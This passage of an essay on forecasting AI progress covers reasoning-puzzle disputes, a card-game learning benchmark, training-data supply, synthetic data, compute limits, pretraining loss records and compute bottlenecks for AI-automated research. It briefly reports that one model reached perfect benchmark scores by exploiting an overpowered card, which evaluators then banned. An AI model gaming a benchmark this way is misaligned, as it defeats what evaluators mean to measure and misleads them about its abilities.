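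The third objection rests on too few trials to give a reliable success rate, as Lawsen acknowledged. Writing the program is also a different skill from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake, and the program is a standard exercise that models have seen many times. Shojaee and colleagues compare using tools here to using software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair defence if the aim is to study how models reason, but predicting AI progress depends more on what models can do with the tools they will actually have.

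Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position at each step. It still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But it solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, when the puzzles were solvable. The hardest ones had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few safe ways across. So the Apple team had found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi but had misjudged what made River Crossing hard.

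A steady error rate, as in LeCun's formula, could explain much of the weakness. In one of Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, which is what one would expect if it got each move wrong with a probability of 0.67%. The same error rate would give:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
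| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse on a plot of success against the number of disks. A constant error rate would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, because the models' trouble was in carrying it out. But it doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, or why models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

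Later models did better, but most still collapsed on harder puzzles. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi puzzles by itself and 91% with help from planning software. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini models succeeded at stacking blocks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models at several levels of difficulty. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely at the fourth Tower of Hanoi level, and all the models failed the hardest puzzles about measuring water with jugs.

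The dispute shows that rebuttals need checking as well as claims. People who doubted Apple's conclusion had good reasons, but many of them accepted a reply whose main calculation was wrong. Anyone could have checked it by multiplying 255 moves by ten tokens per move. A flaw in a negative result weakens the evidence for a limit, but the critic still has to show that the flaw caused the failures.

### Which failures are likely to last

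A failure is stronger evidence of a lasting limit if it persists across models of different generations and sizes, and across different training methods and ways of running the models. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, sees little point in ranking obsolete models against each other, but thinks that a failure they all share may point to a fundamental limitation. This evidence is weaker when the models are similar, because models built in nearly the same way can share a weakness that a differently trained model doesn't have.

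It also helps if a known mechanism predicts the failure and, preferably, how it grows as the task gets harder. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives a curve for how accuracy falls as small errors accumulate. On one task, finding the largest sum of non-neighbouring numbers in a list, every model tested followed the curve. A mechanism also suggests what would remove the failure. If accumulated errors are the cause, better checking should help a lot and a cleverer plan only a little.

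Finally, the failure should show up on tasks that the models can't have seen in training. The same paper repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with randomly numbered disks, so that memorised solutions wouldn't help, and accuracy collapsed as before. New tasks also make it less likely that memorised answers will be mistaken for progress. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. The models may have seen the older problems in training.

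### Learning from experience

In mid-2026, language models' limited ability to learn on the job seemed to have all of these features. A new employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use the text in its context, which is the text it is currently processing, but it doesn't retain what it learned there after the conversation ends.

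The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on AI's inability to learn on the job in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never touched the instrument. Each leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes notes for the next. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play this way. Patel thought that models were in much the same position, and that this would keep them from replacing many workers even if they were very capable on their first day. He did not think the limit would last forever, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as people do by 2032. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from earlier that year, also listed continuous learning among the breakthroughs that very fast progress would probably need.

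The obvious workarounds were to give models a longer context, let them keep written notes, or train them further on what they had experienced.

Epoch AI built a test of the first two, EBR-bench, and described its first results in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Each model played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a complicated card game, 10 or 30 times, and was told that only the last fifth of its games would count. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could write notes for itself. Epoch chose the game because it requires hardly any spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models probably hadn't learned it in training. The maximum score was 21 objectives, and an experienced human player had reached 20.

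In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below that, and they were no better after 30 games than at the start. Newer models outscored those from a year earlier only because they started higher. The models also made poor use of their practice games, trying few of the options for starting cards even though this choice can double the best possible score. Fatigue uses up a player's cards and ends the day sooner. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1, and random play took 3.5.

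Epoch then gave the models an expert's strategy guide, in effect a very good set of notes. They gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch also varied how long the context could grow before software condensed it into a summary, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with early summaries than with late ones, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch thought it plausible that training on the game would raise scores, but did not try it. Higher scores from such training would have shown that developers can teach a model one more game, but not that a model can learn a new game by itself.

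An outside auditor, Generality Labs, praised the game as a test but thought the setup kept models from learning as well as they could. Epoch AI agreed that better support might help but kept most of the setup, because it wanted to know how well models organise their own notes. It introduced a better measure of learning, which compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it plays only two and must do its best immediately. In July the difference was about zero or negative.

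The results changed within three months. In its October *EBR-bench update*, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same trick. Epoch banned the card because it let players skip most of what the test was meant to measure, and found that the ban made little difference to several other leading models. Even with the ban, the best models now do better on average than the median human player, and occasionally match the best human. They also learn more. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

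ARC Prize's staff had similarly expected people to keep one advantage in unfamiliar games, needing fewer actions to work out what to do. But in the setup that kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

So a failure that had persisted through a year of new models, on a fresh task and with a plausible mechanism behind it, shrank in a single autumn. Both the mechanism and the year of failures were weaker evidence of a lasting limit than they seemed. Fixed weights prevent a model from storing lessons in its weights, but they set no particular limit on how much it can learn from notes. The early models took bad notes, and Epoch AI found that more capable models wrote better ones. The failures persisted for a year because the models were all poor at note-taking, a skill that general improvements could raise.

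Part of Patel's argument still holds. Lessons from a card game are easy to put into words, unlike those from playing the saxophone, and ten games provide much less experience than a year in an office. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, the top entry just keeps earlier experience in its context, and its gains are modest. A model that could safely update its weights from daily work might still be far more useful than one that relies on notes.

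A limit is a bottleneck on progress only if it holds back other improvements, and there is little sign that models' failure to learn from repeated play did so. In the first half of 2026, the best models still learned nothing measurable from playing the same game 30 times, but OpenAI's pretraining loss was already falling much faster than before.

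## Will a resource run out, or can it be replaced?

Shortages of resources are easier to forecast than limits on what models can learn, because people can count resources. Judging whether anything can replace a resource is harder. The best-studied case is training text. Researchers estimated the supply of good text in 2022 and raised their figure about thirtyfold two years later. Developers have also found several partial substitutes.

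### How much text is there?

Villalobos and colleagues published their forecast in 2022 and a heavily revised version in 2024:

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text that counts | Books, scientific papers, news and the better web pages | Public text on the indexed web, after filtering |
| Use of each text | Once | Several times |
| Usable supply | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) |
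| Date of exhaustion | Before 2026 | 2026 to 2032, most likely around 2028 |

The 2024 estimate starts from the size of Google's index, estimated at roughly 250 billion pages with some 7,000 characters each. At four characters per token, that is a little over 400 trillion tokens, close to the study's median of about 500 trillion. The study then adjusts for quality and repetition. If developers keep a quarter of the 500 trillion tokens and get 2.5 times as much use out of them through repetition, the effective supply is about 310 trillion.

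Two findings from 2023 explain most of the change. Carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful than books and papers, train models just as well. Models can also train on the same text several times with little loss in performance. The 2022 version had classed most web text as lower quality and projected that text of this kind would run out some time between 2030 and 2050.

A thirtyfold increase in supply moved the date by only about four years, because training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they grow thirtyfold in about 3.9 years. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. From there, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in 3.4 years if they grew 2.4-fold a year, but would take 7.4 years if they grew 1.5-fold a year.

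Llama 3's training set was larger than the entire supply of high-quality text estimated in the 2022 forecast, so the forecast was roughly right about demand. Models kept improving anyway because the forecast had defined usable text too narrowly. Claims that still put the limit at 10 trillion tokens are out of date, since developers passed that number in 2024.

The later limit may already be close. Developers often train a model on far more text than would make the best use of their training compute, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as that optimum, and suggest that the total is hundreds of trillions of tokens. Some of those tokens are probably repeats or model-written text. But if the figure is right, the largest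 runs have reached the central estimate of the supply, and further growth in training data depends on the substitutes.

### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models and fitted a formula to the results. If U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of extra passes after the first, the text is worth as much as

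U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

tokens of fresh text. The first few repeats count almost fully, and later ones add less and less:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, four passes through the data postpone a shortage by about a year and a half compared with a single pass, and unlimited passes by just over three years. The 2028 date already includes some of this gain, so adding the full amount would count part of it twice. The formula comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), much smaller than today's leading models.

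Repetition also limits how selective developers can be. If they keep only the best text, they have to repeat it dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works less well than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

### Text written by models

The obvious way to get more text is to have models generate it. A well-known objection is "model collapse", which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

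When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and cannot pass it on. After many rounds, only the most common material remains, along with errors inherited from earlier models.

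In their main experiment, however, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original text at each generation. When they kept a random 10% of it, the models deteriorated only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each generation on all the human text plus the output of every earlier generation. Small language models then stopped deteriorating, as did models that generate images and molecules.

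They also proved why this happens in a simple case, fitting a linear formula to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, each round of random errors adds one unit to the expected squared error, so ten generations add ten units. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its errors move the result a tenth as far and add a hundredth of a unit of squared error. The total added is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64 units, however many generations follow.

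Labs have no reason to delete the human text they own, so it is more realistic to assume that they will add synthetic data to it than replace it. Model collapse is therefore a poor argument that synthetic data must fail. But synthetic data can be harmless and still be less useful than fresh human text, and the forecast of a shortage depends on how useful synthetic data is.

The best evidence on that is mixed. Model-written text worked well as a supplement to human text but badly as a replacement for it when Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large datasets, models trained on a mix of one-third model-reworded web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on reworded pages alone was no faster, and models trained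 on textbook-style text written by a model did worse on many subjects.

When the Chinese lab Moonshot built its Kimi K2 model in 2025, it compared training on reworded text with repeating the original. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9% correctly. Rewording helps a model learn facts that are already written down, but it cannot supply new ones. To get new material, a lab needs a way to check whether a model's output is correct.

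### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning can replace human examples of reasoning when software can check the answer. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which received no such examples during its reinforcement learning stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Anthropic has since put several OpenAI models on its own index of capabilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, lists the scores alongside the models' pretraining losses:

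| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four, but o1 and o3 both scored higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A lab that had run out of text could evidently have kept improving its models for some time.

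It is less clear how widely these gains apply. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on all except WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task. If so, reinforcement learning replaces text best on tasks for which developers have built suitable exercises.

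### Learning more from each example

By the age of 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words. Leading language models are trained on hundreds of thousands of times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because children also see, touch and try things, and evolution has given them a brain suited to learning. But it shows that a system can learn language from far fewer words than current models need.

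In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues looked for ways to train better models with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Very large models trained for many passes memorise their data and get worse on new text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of each model's errors. Together these changes matched the loss of their baseline with about a fifth of the data. They used only 200 million tokens. Their fitted trends suggest that the saving persists with more data, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading model.

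Patel and Han asked how much past progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. They trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs had cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold.

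This twelvefold saving is in compute, and the datasets themselves grew much larger. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while later ones drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to pick the useful pages. Patel and Han see a risk that, if pretraining has improved mainly through better data, this source of improvement will stall once developers have collected and filtered everything, unless synthetic data can take over. They did not test synthetic data and had no particular reason to expect it to fail.

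The paper also warns against applying its result directly to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful selection of its training text, but a large one can absorb a great deal of mediocre text. Better model designs also made very large training runs possible, an effect the experiment couldn't measure.

These substitutes can be compared by how long they would postpone a shortage. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a method that makes text go five times as far postpones a shortage by less than two years. Two such methods would postpone it by almost four years if their effects multiplied, but the effects may overlap. For example, Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving already relies on many passes over the same text. One-off gains can therefore refute a forecast that progress will slow in 2028 but leave a similar forecast for 2035 standing. To remove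 the limit permanently, developers would need a method that keeps producing useful data as compute grows, and reinforcement learning is the best candidate so far.

### Power and chips

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. Their report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, gives these central estimates in arithmetic operations:

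| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays inside the run, as chips wait for one another | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power was the tightest of these limits, but it would still allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed. The estimate assumes that developers can spread one run over several sites, with between 2 and 45 gigawatts available in total. For chips, the main obstacles were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of memory itself.

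The data estimate is 40 times as high as the one Villalobos and colleagues gave that same summer, when they estimated that there was enough text for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Sevilla and colleagues also counted images, audio and video. Neither figure is wrong, but someone could make data look scarce or plentiful by choosing which one to quote.

Recent training runs have been much smaller than any of these limits. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each used less than 10²⁶ operations, including models that advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he put many of them far below that. Even 10²⁶ is a two-thousandth of the power limit for 2030, and a run of that size growing fourfold a year would take about five and a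 half years to reach the limit. Other labs' runs may be larger, and companies also need power and chips for experiments and for serving users. But a forecast that assumed the best models of 2026 would need enormous single runs was wrong about demand.

An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, which is a lot for a university but affordable for a leading lab. This estimate excludes staff, failed runs and all the earlier research.

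### A test in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *AI Goes Mainstream*, a review of the past five years. The panel credited the main advances to scaling, meaning the use of ever more compute and data. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel judged that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models cost too much. The panel expected the next phase to rely on cleverer algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

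Twelve days later, OpenAI published its previously private pretraining losses for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased internal model out of their fit and calculated a sevenfold acceleration beginning in February 2026. The exact multiple depends on how one draws the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

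OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the record as confirmation that pretraining was still improving. The record does refute the claim that a data shortage had already halted pretraining at OpenAI, but not the forecast that developers will soon have used all the human text. A plot of loss against time also can't show how much of the improvement came from data, compute or algorithms. If most of it came from algorithms, the AI100 panel was right about where progress would come from, even if it was too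 pessimistic about pretraining.

Overall AI progress sped up even as pretraining at the leading lab nearly stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Its scores for the best OpenAI models rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Anyone who had seen the loss figures in 2025 might have concluded that the data wall had arrived, even though capabilities were improving faster than before.

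#### Was OpenAI catching up?

The stall may have had little to do with data. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its earlier models had used. gw estimates that five or six months passed between that model and the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. A very large run takes three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping increases in scale. gw's "null hypothesis to beat" is that ordinary research and unused compute explain the sudden improvement.

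If so, the rate since February overstates how fast pretraining can improve in the long run. METR's two rates add up to a fall of about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, an average of about 0.047 a year. That average is twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one.

Anthropic's figures support part of this explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Both companies could draw on the same internet, so if a general shortage of text had caused OpenAI's stall, Anthropic should have had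 similar trouble.

OpenAI may have been working through a backlog, but that cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also began falling faster. 机器之心 describes a sharp drop in loss for an internal Anthropic model from November, though that is only one model. Whether or not OpenAI was catching up, the record counts against the idea that data was already holding pretraining back in 2026. The two explanations differ mainly in what they imply for 2027. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon start falling more slowly.

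In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist broke Epoch AI's capability index down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, a forecaster who treated the second jump as a new acceleration of the whole field would be counting one advance twice.

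#### Why other measures show no break

Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows the jump in capabilities in early 2026 that one might expect if pretraining improved so suddenly. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's results depend both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens together, for instance to plan, check and start again. OpenAI's models have improved in these two respects at different times, and models can write at length on both indexes.

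On this view, better use of long outputs could have raised scores in 2024 and 2025 while loss barely moved. In 2026, better prediction could have started raising scores just as the gains from long outputs slowed, leaving the overall trend about the same. This is a hypothesis from a METR note, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. One could test it by limiting how much each model may write. If the hypothesis is right, the break in early 2026 should then be easier to see.

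The shape of OpenAI's curve might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and GPT-4o would look worse than it was. That could make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it would not explain a fall that began almost two years later. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

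The lowest possible loss is also unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's weaknesses. A future slowdown could therefore mean that models are approaching that minimum, even with plenty of data left. A shortage of human text, by contrast, should affect several labs at about the same time and slow progress on prose before code. Both published records are for code.

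## How far can one slow input hold back the rest?

A shortage of one input slows progress most when no other input can replace it. Compute for experiments may be such an input. If AI systems take over the work of AI research, a lab can add researchers by running more copies of a model, but testing their ideas still takes chips. Some people expect a software intelligence explosion anyway, a self-reinforcing speed-up in which AI improves AI software without more hardware. Others expect the wait for experiments to end the speed-up early.

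### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend six of them thinking, writing code and analysing results, and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers' work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 weeks, about 2.2 times as fast as before. Even if their work took no time, the experiments would still take four weeks, and the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

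The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 in the example.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the experiments still take four weeks. Researchers with unlimited time to think might design experiments that take half as long, or stop the unpromising ones early. The project would then take two weeks, a fivefold speed-up. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments, and economists have a standard formula for this kind of replacement.

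### The constant-elasticity formula

Applied to AI research, the formula is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of AI software progress, with today's pace as 1.
- K is the compute available for research, with today's amount as 1.
- L is research labour, human and AI together, with today's amount as 1.
- α (alpha) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Labour has the remaining weight, 1 − α.
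- ρ (rho) is at most 1 and sets how easily one input can replace the other.

Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising lab will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without the other.

If K stays at 1, ρ is negative and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches a cap of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1, where Y = 1/(α/K + (1 − α)/L). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and there is no cap. With equal weights, a hundred times as much labour then makes progress ten times as fast.

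| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no cap |

A small change in ρ makes an enormous difference with unlimited labour, but with ten times the labour the last three rows range only from 2.4 to 3.2. Estimating ρ from the early stages of automation would therefore require very precise measurements.

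The cap also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of 30% instead of 50%, the cap for ρ = −0.4 rises from 5.7 to about 20. With a weight of 70%, it drops to 2.4.

These are caps on the pace of progress, and 5.7 times today's pace would still be very fast. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Once a lab with fixed compute nears its cap, adding researchers can no longer make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows.

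### An estimate from manufacturing

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, as Epoch AI acknowledged, so it used one from American manufacturing as an example. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in that sector, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought complementarity this strong would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson quotes this argument and disputes it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

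According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ in various settings range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, the cap would then range from about 2 to about 100.

Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms normally cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase would take about ten and a half years. If the manufacturing estimate applied, its cap of 5.7 would rule out fitting that progress into one year, but a ρ only slightly closer to zero would raise the cap to 32, which would allow it.

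One of Davidson's objections is that studies of this kind usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. An explosion would change the ratio of labour to compute by several orders of magnitude, and no one has tested the formula over such a range.

The formula doesn't account for an input changing in kind, which is a good reason to distrust a cap estimated from small changes. In 1900, a manager could have measured how much more arithmetic a clerk does with extra abacuses, and would have found little gain beyond the first. Using ρ = −0.4 in the formula, the manager would have concluded that no amount of calculating equipment could make the same staff more than 5.7 times as productive. That might have been true of abacuses, but with electronic computers one clerk can now do billions of times as much arithmetic. AI researchers may differ from human ones as much as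 computers do from abacuses, though this doesn't show that AI research has no cap.

The time allowed for adjustment also matters. Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years finds methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be too optimistic, because finding a better way to do research might itself take many experiments.

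Manufacturing data also mostly measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems that do research may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one in the company instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but better researchers would plausibly get more out of each experiment.

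### Compute or experiments?

Davidson also objects that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The supposedly fixed input would then grow along with the supply of AI researchers.

A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, since some methods work in small models and fail in big ones. Better algorithms don't reduce the compute these experiments need, because labs build more capable models as algorithms improve. But labs have been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Davidson argues that if these experiments were a real bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed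 down, and it didn't. This is one of his better arguments, but labs also hired many more researchers in those years, who may have made up for the loss.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity directly from data on AI labs. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year, and looked at how the labs' mix of compute and staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

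Treating compute itself as the input gave an elasticity of 2.58, far above 1. This implies that if compute halved in price relative to wages, labs would use about six times as much of it per researcher. With the manufacturing figure of 0.7, they would use only about 1.6 times as much. On this estimate, compute and labour replace each other easily, so slow growth in one does not cap overall progress.

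Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of −0.10 when they treated the number of near-frontier experiments as the input. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

The same labs produced both results because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they switch to a cheaper substitute. But an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew so quickly. When labs spend a growing share of their budgets on something as its price rises, they presumably can't do without it.

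The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that every lab spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second estimate is supposed to show how labs trade off near-frontier experiments against labour, but the number of these experiments is research compute divided by the compute of the training runs, so it never changes in their data. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research.

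A lab could do much better by checking its own records for how often methods that worked at a thousandth of the size of its largest model also worked at full size. If they nearly always did, the first estimate would be closer to the truth.

The cap also depends on whether a lab can move compute between the three uses that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At OpenAI's reported ratio, a lab that moved half of its training compute into research would have 2.5 times as much compute for experiments as before. It would then train smaller or fewer models, so the move could relieve a shortage only temporarily.

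### No cap doesn't guarantee an explosion

Even if labour could replace compute perfectly, AI research might get harder faster than AI researchers got better. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality, A, with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

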